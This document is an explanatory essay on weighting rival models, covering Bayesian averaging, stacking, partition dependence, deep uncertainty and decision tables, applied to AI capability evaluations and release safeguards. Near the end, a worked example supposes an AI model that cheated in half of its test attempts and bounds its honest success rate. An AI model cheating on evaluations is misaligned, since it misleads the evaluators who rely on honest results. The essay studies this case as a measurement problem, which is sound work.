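Here p(Mₖ) is the prior probability of model k, set before seeing the data. The other factor, p(data | Mₖ), is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the parameter values the analyst considered plausible beforehand. Raftery, Painter and Volinsky (2005), in *BMA*, define the weight as the probability that a model is correct, given that one of the models considered is correct.

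*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the condition fails. The data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4, but the eight candidate models are centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging puts all its weight on the model centred on 3, because it is the nearest. With 100 observations averaging exactly 3.4, the odds for 3 over 4 are about 22,000 to 1, although both are wrong.

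The weights are also sensitive to choices of prior that hardly affect anything else. Suppose a parameter is probably between −1 and 1. Bell-shaped priors with standard deviations of 10 and 1,000 are both almost flat over that range. Yet Yao and colleagues note that switching to the wider prior divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 100. The wider prior puts most of its probability on values that the data rule out.

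They recommend stacking, which chooses weights by prediction. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gave to the missing observation. After repeating this for all the observations, the analyst finds the weights that maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | the other data, Mₖ)

In the bell-curve example, stacking gives a combination of models instead of a single wrong one. It still can't recover the true curve, because no mixture of the candidates matches it. Adding a second copy of the model centred on 4 doesn't change the stacked prediction, but in Bayesian averaging with equal priors it doubles that model's share of the prior.

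Stacking assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones, and its weights can be unstable in small samples. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives a Bayesian justification for using cross-validation when the true model isn't one of the candidates. The result is weaker when nobody can specify the true model, as is usually the case with AI capabilities.

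METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports the kind of test that predictive weights require. It removed one family of related tasks at a time, refitted each success curve, and checked the curve's predictions for the missing family. The curve with a single slope for all AI models predicted best. It puts the uncorrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 8 h 21 min, well below the headline figure. The Weibull, LOESS and most of the other logistic curves predicted about as well, so there is reason not to rely on the best one alone.

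When there are no held-out data to settle a choice, an evaluator can ask experts to weight the options. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) gives the example of deaths within 30 days of open surgery on the aorta, the body's main artery. The rate was 5% in a clinical trial and 8% in routine hospital data, and someone has to judge which figure better represents future patients. Using expert weights assumes that people can give a meaningful probability that each figure is the better one.

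Equal weights require neither data nor experts, and anyone can check the arithmetic. They make sense if there is no reason to favour any model. But they depend on how the evaluator drew up the list, since including a near-copy of one model gives its assumptions a second share of the weight.

### Weighing treatments in health economics

Health economists often judge whether a treatment is worth funding by its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Trials usually last only a few years, so analysts need models to extend the results over patients' lifetimes. Analysts commonly present several scenarios, but Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the scenarios were rarely combined formally. The group reports the results of combining them in two papers.

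The 2009 paper compares open surgery with a less invasive repair for an aneurysm, a dangerous swelling, of the aorta. Three questions about death rates were in dispute, and a model could include or leave out each effect, which made eight models. The researchers derived weights from two standard criteria:

AIC = −2 log L + 2q

BIC = −2 log L + q log n

A model's weight is proportional to exp(−AIC/2) or exp(−BIC/2). Akaike's information criterion, AIC = 2q − 2 ln L, estimates how well a model would predict new data. The Bayesian information criterion, BIC = q ln n − 2 ln L, is based on an approximation to the marginal likelihood, so it is suited to finding the true model when that model is on the list. Here L is the highest likelihood the model can achieve, q is its number of parameters and n is the number of patients. With about 1,000 patients, BIC adds a penalty of almost 7 points for each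 extra parameter, compared with 2 for AIC.

| Disputed effect | Probability under AIC | Probability under BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Trial patients die of heart and artery disease at a different rate from the general population | 55% | 9% |
| The newer repair changes deaths from heart and artery disease | 80% | 26% |
| The newer repair changes deaths from aneurysms | 71% | 18% |

The base case, which included all three effects, gave the newer repair a 1.1% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY. Without any of these effects, the chance was 52%. The average over the eight models was 6.9% with AIC weights and 35% with BIC weights. Jackson and colleagues favoured AIC because they thought the causes of death were too complex for any listed model to be true.

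The choice between AIC and BIC weights made no difference to the funding decision at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, because the averaged cost per QALY was above it with both (£92,800 with AIC and £24,900 with BIC). At a threshold of £40,000, the choice would have changed the decision, and the chance of being cost-effective was 30% with AIC weights and 80% with BIC weights.

AIC weights also imply a prior. Jackson and colleagues explain that they are equivalent to BIC weights combined with a prior that favours larger models. With 1,000 observations, that prior would give 92% to a model with two parameters and 8% to a model with one. The averages also assumed that the three questions were independent. When the researchers instead assumed that the newer repair changed both kinds of death or neither, the AIC result rose from about 7% to 11%.

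*Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* (Jackson, Sharples and Thompson, 2010) compares implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, with drug treatment. The researchers had data on 965 patients, with an average follow-up of 3.7 years and few deaths after the age of 80, and their models differed mainly in what they assumed about the risk of death in old age. In the base case the risk stopped rising at 70, while in others it followed a curve.

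This time, each weight was the estimated probability that the model would predict a new data set better than the other models would. The researchers scored how well each model predicted each observation from the other observations. They then randomly changed the importance of the observations 1,000 times and counted how often each model scored best.

| Models | Total weight | Chance that defibrillators are cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY |
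|---|---|---|
| Base case, constant risk after 70 | 0% | 67% |
| Three variants with the same age assumption | 28% | 67 to 69% |
| Fourth-degree curve for age | 66% | 6% |
| Five other age curves | 5% | 7 to 36% |

The averaged chance was 23%, and a second scoring method gave 25%. The cost per QALY rose from about £17,000 in the base case to about £30,000 in the average, so a funder with a limit of £20,000 would have reversed its decision. Weights proportional to the predictive scores themselves would have given the fourth-degree curve over 99% of the weight. The researchers thought a few deaths at old ages had strongly influenced that curve's good fit, and the repeated reweighting reduced their influence.

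An evaluator who extends METR's curves to tasks longer than any in METR's suite has the same difficulty. The models differ most where there is least data, but their weights are based on how well they fit the existing data.

The 2010 paper also describes a limit that applies to METR's two figures. The researchers tried models that merged or dropped some kinds of hospital stay, but could not weight them against the other ten models because the data were arranged differently, and likelihoods from different data sets aren't on a common scale. METR's two figures rest on different tasks and task lengths, so their fits aren't directly comparable either. To weight them, an evaluator would need a model that covered both analyses, or expert judgement.

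### Scenarios, averages and extra parameters

Jackson and colleagues recommended in 2009 that averaging supplement scenario analysis, not replace it, because the separate results show how the decision would change if new evidence shifted people's beliefs.

Another approach is to turn the structural choice into an uncertain parameter. *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* (Jackson, Bojke and colleagues, 2011) recommends expanding the model until its parameters cover all the structural choices. In the aneurysm example, the analyst would always include an effect of the newer repair and give its size a probability distribution concentrated near zero. Averaging a model that has the effect with one that doesn't is a cruder version of this, since it puts some of the probability on an effect of exactly zero.

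One treatment of task length leaves the headline horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 unchanged, and the other reduces it by 36%. METR cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%, so an evaluator could treat the size of the reduction as unknown. If every value in that range were equally likely, the chance of a horizon above 8 hours would be about 55%, ignoring sampling uncertainty. This calculation includes the intermediate cases that a two-model average leaves out, but the equal weighting is only an illustration.

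Bojke, Claxton and colleagues, in *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, go further and conclude that structural uncertainty can inform a decision about more research only if it is expressed as a parameter. A parameter does help with that decision. For example, an evaluator who has a distribution for the task-length error can calculate how much it would help to pay more people to do the long tasks. But the conclusion is too strong, because an analyst can treat the identity of the right model as a parameter too. If the weights are sound probabilities, the between-model variance already measures how much learning which model is right would reduce uncertainty on average.

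Jackson and colleagues warned in 2009 that routinely fitting large models with too little data leads to worse predictions. When data are scarce, the distribution for a larger model's new parameter has to come from experts. *Using Expert Elicitation to Resolve Issues of Structural Uncertainty* (Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel, 2006) proposes this approach. The disagreement is then about a distribution instead of weights, which is still progress if experts find it easier to estimate the size of an error than the probability that a model is true.

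### The argument for averaging

The case for acting on an average has three premises:

1. A decision needs one probability distribution over the possible outcomes.
2. The listed models are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility.
3. The weights are the probabilities that the models are correct.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows from the rules of probability. The mixture formula gives the probability of an outcome by multiplying its probability under each model by the probability of that model, then adding the products.

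The best argument for requiring a single distribution is that the usual alternative, relying on the best-fitting model, already implies one, because it in effect gives that model a weight of 100%. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues argue in *Bayesian model averaging* that ignoring the uncertainty in this choice leads to overconfident inferences and riskier decisions. A developer also needs a distribution to calculate expected harm.

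But a developer can make some decisions without calculating expected harm. If safeguards are worthwhile under every model, the weights don't matter. If the models disagree, the developer could choose the action whose worst case is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The premise therefore holds only for people who have chosen a decision rule that uses probabilities, such as expected value.

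The requirement that the models be exclusive and exhaustive is most plausible for factual questions with few possible answers, such as whether Claude Opus 4.6 had seen solutions to the public tasks in training. Even there, an evaluator needs to know how much any exposure helped. The requirement is much less plausible for success curves. Nobody has shown that an AI model's success rate follows a logistic or a Weibull curve exactly, and the two could both be wrong. Some of the curves also overlap, since every fixed-slope logistic curve is also a standard logistic curve. A defender can treat the probabilities as conditional on one of the listed models being correct, as Raftery and colleagues do, but a probability that depends on a false condition is a poor guide to action.

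Bayes' rule produces weights that are probabilities if the priors are sound and the true model is among those listed. The aneurysm study shows how hard it is to meet those conditions. The same data gave one effect a probability of 55% or 9%, depending on the criterion, and these can't both be the probability that the effect is real. Careful expert judgements can also be probabilities, and without explicit weights each reader has to weigh the scenarios informally. Weights from stacking, or from the defibrillator study's predictive contest, aren't meant to be the probability that a model is true.

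People who average models to improve predictions can drop the last two premises and argue from results. Jackson and colleagues' 2009 paper cites simulations by Burnham and Anderson in which averaged predictions were consistently better than those of a single selected model. Yao and colleagues found that stacking predicted best in most of their simulations. This is a better argument for averaging METR's success curves, because METR can check the predictions against held-out tasks. It doesn't support averaging rival estimates of epidemics or other rare disasters, because there are too few outcomes to test the weights.

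## How weights become arbitrary and hide deep uncertainty

When evaluators can't check weights against outcomes, two careful people may set them differently. A weight is arbitrary when equally defensible ways of setting it give materially different results and no available evidence favours one of them. Whether a difference is material depends on the decision. If every defensible weight puts an AI model on the same side of the capability threshold that decides the matter, the choice of weight doesn't affect the decision. If a feasible test would show which weight is right, the weight is provisional rather than arbitrary until someone runs the test.

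### The list can decide the average

METR's standard analysis gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of 11 h 59 min, and correcting for errors in task length reduces it to 7 h 38 min. An evaluator who weights the two figures equally gets 9 h 48 min. Suppose a colleague points out that the corrected figure depends on the success curve and lists it four times, once for each curve in the scenario grid (7 h 38 min, 7 h 04 min, 7 h 51 min and 6 h 49 min). Weighting all five entries equally gives an average of 8 h 16 min. The model would cross a nine-hour threshold on the first list but not on the second. The longer list cuts the weight on the uncorrected figure from a half to a fifth without any new evidence about the model.

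This is partition dependence, the change in an equally weighted average when someone lists the same possibilities in finer or coarser pieces. It can raise the average as well as lower it, as other lists from the same grid show:

| Entries, all weighted equally | Total weight on uncorrected figures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, uncorrected and corrected | 1/2 | 9 h 48 min |
| Standard curve uncorrected, four curves corrected | 1/5 | 8 h 16 min |
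| Four curves uncorrected, standard curve corrected | 4/5 | about 10 h 04 min |
| Four curves uncorrected, four curves corrected | 1/2 | about 9 h 01 min |

An evaluator can limit the damage by first dividing the weight between the main questions. If the uncorrected and corrected cases get half each, and the four corrected curves share their half, the average is 9 h 40 min, close to the original 9 h 48 min. But someone still has to decide what the main questions are. For example, if METR's eight-hour cap on task lengths lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 12.5%, the middle of the range for recent models, the horizon would be about 10 h 29 min. The standard-curve average is then about 10 h 02 min if capping counts as a third way to treat task lengths and gets a third of the weight, but about 10 h 31 min if it counts as a second kind of correction and shares the corrected half.

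Asking experts for weights doesn't avoid the problem. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities drift towards equal shares of whatever list they see. They suggest that people start by giving every item the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Runge and Scherbaum (2012), in *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA*, describe the same bias among earthquake experts, who tend to give each model less weight when there are more models. (PSHA is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, the estimation of how often the ground at a site will shake with a given strength.)

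They add that scoring every model and rescaling the scores to sum to one has a similar effect, and may wrongly suggest that a result is robust. For example, 20 models with similar scores each get a weight of about 5%. Dropping any one of them barely changes the average, even if all 20 share the same doubtful assumption. Runge and Scherbaum built software that instead asks an expert to compare a few models at a time. It then calculates the full set of weights that best fits the answers and reports how far the answers contradict each other. This makes the expert's weights more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

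### Models that fit the data equally well

Evidence about which model predicts best could settle the weights, but METR's test on held-out task families didn't separate the success curves well enough to support precise ones. Several curves predicted almost as well as the best one, including the version with the modelling mistake that METR had just corrected. That mistake had added about two and a half hours to the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 but barely changed how well the curve predicted.

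The scores are probably so close because the curves differ most on very long tasks, of which METR had few.

An independent analyst found the same problem in 2026 when forecasting METR's time horizons. The analyst fitted four growth patterns to the data: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four fit the past data equally well, with a Brier score of 0.067 (the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the result, counted as 1 or 0), but their forecasts differed greatly. In the version that levels off, AI almost never reaches a 50% horizon of one month, while in the other three it reaches any horizon eventually.

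If an evaluator weights the four patterns equally, the chance that AI ever reaches a one-month horizon is about 75%, only because three of the four listed patterns keep growing. If the evaluator leaves out the pattern that levels off, the chance is close to 100%. With all four patterns, the evaluator also can't calculate a mean date, because one of the possibilities is "never".

A second measure of fit, based on the log probability each pattern gave to held-out data, differed by at most about 6 points between patterns. The analyst treated this as a tie, but a common formula for turning such scores into weights would favor the best pattern over the worst by about 400 to 1 (e⁶ ≈ 403). A METR researcher suggested that data going back to 2019 would fit some of the patterns poorly. Adding that data instead made the patterns harder to tell apart, shrinking the largest gap to about 3 points, or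 odds of about 20 to 1 by the same formula. The weights still depended heavily on how the analyst interpreted a small difference in scores.

### When the right model isn't on the list

Evaluators can only weight models that somebody has built. All of METR's curves predict an AI's success on a task from how long the task takes a human, so they treat two tasks of the same length as equally hard for the AI. METR thought dropping this assumption would be reasonable, but couldn't do so in the same study.

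The independent analyst let difficulty differ from length and found that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Allowing for this variation cut the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from METR's figure of about 15 minutes to 0.8 minutes. Barry's Bayesian model also let difficulty differ from length, but its 80% horizons for the best recent models were longer than METR's. Barry suspects that much of the disagreement comes from tasks whose lengths researchers had only estimated, because the independent analyst's model counts errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty.

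Before either of them had built a model, nobody could have known whether the missing assumption would raise or lower an average. An evaluator can reserve some weight, say 20%, for "none of these models". The remaining weights then better reflect the evaluator's uncertainty, but the evaluator can't compute the average without a horizon for the 20%.

### What an average of 50% can hide

Suppose two equally weighted models estimate the chance that an AI system could carry out a certain cyber attack. The average is 50% if both estimates are 50%, but also if one is 10% and the other 90%. The same average can therefore come from agreement that the outcome could go either way or from two fairly confident estimates that contradict each other.

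Reporting the total variance doesn't help. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in both cases. Only splitting it into the parts within and between the models, using the formula from the previous section, shows the difference:

| Models' estimates | Within models | Between models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

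If two models give estimates of 10% and 90%, finding out which is right would change the answer a great deal, so the research is probably worth paying for, whereas it would change nothing if both estimates were 50%. The simplest way to show the evaluator which case applies is to print both estimates next to the average.

Even then, a reader may trust the average too much. A weight of one half could mean that good evidence supports the two models equally, or that nobody has any idea which is right.

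### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and Ellsberg's urns

In ordinary risk, people know the probabilities, as with a fair die. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites the economist Frank Knight's 1921 contrast between such risk and uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Knight's case is one form of deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the right model or the probabilities of rival models. METR's success curves come close to Knight's case, since analysts can list several curves but have little basis for saying how probable each one is.

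Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows that people treat the two situations differently. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown mixture. You win a prize if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first urn either way.

No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences. Preferring the first urn for a bet on red implies that this probability is below one half, but preferring the first urn for a bet on black implies that the second urn's probability of black is below one half, so its probability of red is above one half. Yet someone with no reason to favour either colour would average the possible mixtures and get 50%, the same as for the first urn.

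Many decision theorists regard the preference as a mistake. Howard Raiffa pointed out that tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on gives you an even chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains. This is a good reply when you can choose either side of the bet. But a developer deciding whether to release an AI model can't toss a coin to choose whether high or low capability will be harmful, so it remains exposed to being wrong in one direction.

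### Harms that nobody has listed

Carpenter and colleagues argue that the risks of advanced AI go beyond Knightian uncertainty because nobody can list all the harmful events. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has yet imagined. They also warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that could happen.

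They begin with a simple model from insurance:

total loss by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Expected losses equal the yearly rate of catastrophes times the average loss times the number of years. An analyst who relies only on the historical record will estimate a rate of zero for any catastrophe that has never happened. To improve on that estimate, the analyst needs some description of what could go wrong.

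They propose that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes and another group, with experience in insurance, estimate the probability of each story and the losses if it came true. The two groups would remain independent. An agency would combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the results and start another round. US terrorism insurance already includes part of this process. In 2024, a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

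Carpenter and colleagues think the method could also reduce excessive fear, because a detailed story may turn out to be implausible. Its clearest benefit is giving analysts something specific to examine. For example, SaferAI's cyber models have a term for routes to success that nobody has thought of, but the researchers set it to zero. Writing stories would identify some of those routes.

As the proposal acknowledges, the method doesn't show how many possibilities nobody has imagined. The insurers would also have to assign probabilities to events with no record, so they would face Knight's problem again. Partition dependence could return too. If one group writes three stories about attacks on power grids and one about a pandemic, the second group may give power grids too much of the total because they appear three times. The proposal is much more useful for finding missing entries than for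 weighting them.

### Earthquake hazard and the meaning of a weight

Earthquake researchers have used weighted models for decades, and they still disagree about what the weights mean. Zanetti (2023) points out in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that records of strong earthquakes often cover only a few centuries, while fully validating a hazard model would take thousands of years of data. Analysts therefore build a logic tree. Each fork is a disputed choice, such as which equation describes the frequency of earthquakes, and each branch has a weight. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of one complete model. Engineers normally use the mean hazard, which is the weighted average of the models' estimates.

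This calculation assumes that exactly one branch at each fork is right. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real trees can meet this requirement. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the objection holds only if people take a branch to mean that its model is true. A common alternative is to treat a weight as the probability that a model is the one that should be used. This avoids claiming that any model is true, but it makes the weight harder to test, because we can't tell from any earthquake which model people should have used.

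Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, explain the dispute with coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks one of the boys at random and then one of his coins, the chance of heads is

½ × (0.3 + 0.4)/2 + ½ × (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.54

If they pick a coin again before every toss, about 54% of the tosses will be heads in the long run. But if they pick once and keep tossing the same coin, the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues argue that earthquake hazard is like the second case, because a site has one true hazard that doesn't change with each earthquake. So the mean hazard is almost never the true hazard.

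The difference grows when the event can happen repeatedly. With a new pick each time, the chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.2%. With one unknown coin it is about 2.7%, over 12 times as high, because the coin might be one that usually lands heads. The same applies to an AI model that many attackers can use. If evaluators have underestimated its ability, they have underestimated it for every attacker. An analyst who uses the average success rate and treats the attacks as independent will greatly underestimate the chance of a long run of successes.

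An average can fall where few experts would put the answer, as in a new earthquake hazard model for Italy. Zanetti reports that it combines 11 models, whose estimates range from about 3 to 17 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 a year, with a weighted average of 5.7. The two models that the expert panel rated highest give 4.75 and 6.1. Experts who think one of those two is right should expect a figure close to 4.75 or 6.1, and have less confidence in 5.4, the midpoint.

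The way experts agree on weights can also hide disagreement. Under influential US guidance from 1997, experts were asked to agree that a distribution represents their group or the wider scientific community, but they didn't each have to believe it. A panel can therefore agree on weights that none of its members believes. Zanetti adds that experts weight the parts of a model separately and may not see how their choices affect the final hazard. An expert could find two models plausible and still reject the figures they produce.

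### Climate models and the cost of wrong weights

Climate scientists have more data on how well weights perform, at least for short-term forecasts. Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, explains why even a simple average does well. If n models make predictions mᵢ with average M, and the true value is x, then

average of (mᵢ − x)² = average of (mᵢ − M)² + (M − x)²

The left side is the average squared error of the individual models. The last term is the squared error of their average prediction, which can't be larger. If two models predict 6 and 12 and the truth is 8, their squared errors are 4 and 16, with an average of 10. Their average prediction is 9, with a squared error of 1, so it is more accurate than either model. If the truth is 7 instead, the models' squared errors are 1 and 25. The average prediction has a squared error of 4, so it is less accurate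 than the model that predicts 6. The equation guarantees only that the average prediction does at least as well as the models do on average.

Fitted weights can improve on equal weights if there is enough data to set them. Weigel reports a test with 40 years of past seasonal temperature forecasts from two systems. The equally weighted combination was better on average than either system alone, and weights fitted to all 40 years were better still. But weights fitted to less than 20 years of data did worse than equal weights.

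Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010), in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, warn that wrong weights can lose more than the best weights gain. A small calculation shows why. Suppose two models have independent errors that average zero, with variances of 1 and 2. If the better model has weight w, the expected squared error of the combination is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 2

| Weight on the better model | Expected squared error |
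|---|---|
| 2/3 (the best choice) | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 (the best weights, reversed) | 1.00 |

Compared with equal weights, the best weights reduce the error by 0.08, and reversing them increases it by 0.25. An analyst choosing between these two sets would therefore have to identify the better model more than three times in four to beat equal weighting on average.

Long-range climate projections can rarely be checked. Weigel notes that scientists have already used existing observations to tune the models, and that one that describes today's climate well may do worse in a warmer one. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem, since a curve that fits today's AI models may not fit their successors.

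Equal weighting can also be a problem, because many climate models share code, data and assumptions, and weighting the models equally counts the shared parts several times. Similarly, three of the four curves in the Claude Opus 4.6 grid are versions of the logistic curve, so an equal average gives that family three quarters of the weight.

Opinion among climate scientists has since moved towards weighting. Knutti et al. (2017) reply that the risk of overconfidence is serious mainly when there are few models or when a few receive most of the weight, although they accept that there is no agreed way to turn past performance into weights. Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026) write that most researchers now accept the need to account for both the models' performance and the parts they share (*On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*).

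They also show that one popular method can make uncertainty look too small. The method treats the weights as unknown and starts with a probability distribution over possible sets of weights. In an example with 38 artificial models, they compared three starting distributions, each of which gave every model the same expected weight of 1/38. The formula for the variance of these distributions implies that the spread of the weighted averages is about 16%, 71% or 96% of the spread of the models themselves. The largest spread is six times the smallest, even though none of the three distributions favors any model.

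### The case for stating weights anyway

An evaluator who publishes rival results without weights leaves readers to supply their own. Some will pick the headline figure, and others will take the middle of the range. Critics can challenge published weights but not these private ones. The climate evidence suggests that equal weights are often a sensible default.

Zanetti considers three defences of precise weights. The first is that the weights only describe how uncertain the experts are, so they can be precise. But experts who lack the evidence for a precise probability of an earthquake are unlikely to have a precise probability that a model is right. The second is that experts give verbal judgements, such as "fairly likely", and analysts merely translate them into numbers. But the translation is partly arbitrary, and it changes the estimated hazard. The third, which he finds more promising,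 is that analysts must report their uncertainty about models somehow. He agrees, but thinks they can do so without precise weights.

The defence works against publishing only a list of results, but it doesn't justify publishing only the average. An evaluator can use equal weights as a default, label them as such, and also show the separate results and how other weights would change the average.

### Ranges of weights, sets of probabilities and bounds

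The easiest alternative is to report the average for a range of weights. If the uncorrected horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 has weight w and the corrected one has the rest, the average in minutes is

458 + 261w

If the weight w on the uncorrected figure is between 30% and 70%, the average is between 8 h 56 min and 10 h 41 min. It passes nine hours when w is about 31%. Readers can then ask whether they give the uncorrected figure at least that much credence, which is easier than choosing an exact weight. However, someone still has to choose the range, and "30% to 70%" can be as arbitrary as "50%". A range of 0% to 100% only gives the two original figures again.

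A set of probabilities goes further by keeping every probability the evidence allows. For the cyber attack above, an evaluator might report "10% to 90%", or just 10% and 90% if nothing supports the figures in between. Zanetti builds on work by the philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley, in which experts rank sets by confidence. They might have low confidence that a probability is between 1% and 3%, and high confidence that it is below 5%. Decisions with higher stakes require more confidence, so a developer facing a possible catastrophe would use the wider set. The sets can also have gaps, which would let the Italian experts express confidence in figures near 4.75 and near 6.1 without endorsing the figures between them.

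Such sets can be too wide to guide a decision and can change slowly as evidence comes in. Suppose a new test result is nine times as likely if the AI model has the capability as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine, so a set of 10% to 90% becomes 50% to about 99%. But a set of 0% to 100% stays the same however many such results arrive. To learn from evidence, an evaluator has to exclude the extremes beforehand, which is already a judgement about probabilities.

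The economist Charles Manski developed a method that starts with what the data show without further assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time. It suits the earlier example of an AI model that succeeded honestly in two of ten attempts, failed honestly in three and cheated in the other five. If q is the share of the five cheating attempts that would have succeeded honestly, then

honest success rate = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × q

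| Assumption about the cheating attempts | Honest success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20% to 70% |
| They would have succeeded no more often than the honest attempts | 20% to 40% |
| They would have succeeded exactly as often | 40% |

The second assumption is plausible if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. The third produces a single figure but is much harder to defend. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them.

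A developer who only needs to know whether the rate is below 50% can stop at the second row. A developer with a 30% threshold would have to accept a stronger assumption, run more tests or find a way to act without agreed weights. The bounds describe only these ten attempts, and accounting for sampling uncertainty would widen every row, including the last.

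## Decision tables

A developer can often choose sensibly between actions even when people don't agree on how much weight to give rival models. A decision table has a row for each action, a column for each possible state of the world, and entries giving the consequence of each action in each state. The table leaves out probabilities, so people who disagree about them can still use the same entries.

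Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a new AI model is above a dangerous capability threshold. It can release the model with standard safeguards, release it with strong safeguards, or delay. The losses below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and include both harm to the public and the value lost when useful work is blocked or postponed.

| Action | Model is below the threshold | Model is above the threshold |
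|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards | 0 | 100 |
| Strong safeguards | 10 | 60 |
| Delay | 35 | 35 |

Strong safeguards add a loss of 10 in either state because they block some legitimate requests. If the model is above the threshold, they also prevent half of the harm, so the total loss is 50 + 10 = 60. Delay prevents all the harm but loses 35 in benefits in either state.

### Four ways to read the table

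The least controversial step is to look for dominance. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. No action in this table dominates another. If someone proposed another set of safeguards with losses of 15 below the threshold and 65 above it, strong safeguards would be better in both states, and the developer could reject the proposal without discussing probabilities.

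Expected cost multiplies each entry by the probability of its state. If p is the probability that the model is above the threshold,

standard safeguards = 100p

strong safeguards = 10(1 − p) + 60p = 10 + 50p

delay = 35

With p at 10%, the expected costs are 10, 15 and 35, so the developer should use standard safeguards.

The worst-case rule compares only the highest cost of each action. These are 100, 60 and 35, so it selects delay.

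Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also needs no probabilities. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action for the state that actually holds. The best possible cost is 0 below the threshold and 35 above it, and subtracting these from each column gives the regrets:

| Action | Regret if below | Regret if above | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
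| Standard safeguards | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Strong safeguards | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Delay | 35 | 0 | 35 |

The rule selects strong safeguards, the action whose largest regret is smallest. Three reasonable rules have therefore selected three different actions from the same table. A developer that says only that it "weighed the risks" has not disclosed which rule it used.

### Break-even probabilities

A break-even probability is the probability of a state at which two actions are equally good. For a cautious action and a less cautious one,

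break-even probability = extra cost if below / (extra cost if below + saving if above)

Compared with standard safeguards, strong safeguards cost 10 more if the model is below the threshold and save 40 if it is above, so they break even when the probability that it is above is 10/(10 + 40) = 20%. Compared with strong safeguards, delay costs 25 more if the model is below and saves 25 if it is above, so it breaks even at 50%. Standard safeguards therefore have the lowest expected cost below 20%, strong safeguards between 20% and 50%, and delay above 50%.

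A developer can now check whether a dispute over probabilities changes which action is best. If every defensible probability is between 25% and 45%, strong safeguards are best throughout, and nobody needs to settle the weights behind those figures. If the defensible probabilities run from 10% to 60%, each of the three actions is best somewhere in the range. The evaluator should then report that the choice depends on the weights, and give the break-even points of 20% and 50%, where the best action changes.

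An average can hide the fact that two analyses support different actions. For Claude Opus 4.6, one analysis gave about a 73% chance that the time horizon exceeds eight hours, and another gave 27%. If eight hours were the dangerous threshold in this table, someone who trusted the first analysis would delay, and someone who trusted the second would use strong safeguards. The equally weighted average is 50%, where the two actions tie, so it doesn't favor either one.

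### Objections to the rules

The worst-case rule does not take into account how likely each state is, so it would select delay even if the chance that the model is above the threshold were one in a million. It also gives too little weight to ordinary losses. If the loss from delay were 59 instead of 35, the rule would still select delay over strong safeguards, whose worst-case loss is 60, although the loss from strong safeguards would be only 10 if the model turned out to be harmless.

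Defenders of the rule reply, fairly, that it is meant for cases in which nobody can give a probability, but evaluators can usually exclude some probabilities. A compromise is to calculate each action's highest expected cost over the remaining range. With a range of 10% to 45%, these costs are 45 for standard safeguards, 32.5 for strong safeguards and 35 for delay, so the cautious choice is strong safeguards. If the range extends to 60%, they become 60, 40 and 35, and the cautious choice is delay. The compromise uses what the evaluator knows, but someone has to justify the upper end of the range.

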